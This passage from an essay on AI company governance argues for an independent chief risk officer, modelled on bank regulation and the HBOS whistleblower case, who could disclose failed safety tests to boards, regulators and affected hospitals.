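Under all of these remedies, the chief executive still both sells the product and decides what to reveal about it. A company could have a risk officer decide what to reveal instead. The Federal Reserve requires large American banks to employ a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. In an AI company, this would let directors hear about a failed test even if the chief executive didn't want them to.

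Both companies already have senior people in charge of safety, but holding that job doesn't make someone independent. Jain explained OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't show Jain could have made it over Altman's objection. McCandlish owns about as many Anthropic shares as Amodei, so bad news could cost him about as much.

A risk officer whom the chief executive can dismiss offers little protection. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until late 2004, told Parliament that he had lost his job for warning that the bank was selling too aggressively. HBOS denied his account. The bank needed a rescue in 2008. An AI company's risk officer would need a fixed term, pay that doesn't depend on the share price, and the right to go to a regulator without permission. Only the board should be able to remove the officer, and it should have to give the regulator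 its reasons.

A risk officer might warn too much, since people would blame him for missing a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. He should therefore have the power to disclose a danger but not to make the final decision on a launch. At the imaginary company whose model can break into well-defended systems, he would warn the board, the regulator and the hospitals with old software. The chief executive could still call the model the best security tool the company had ever built, as long as he didn't contradict the warning.
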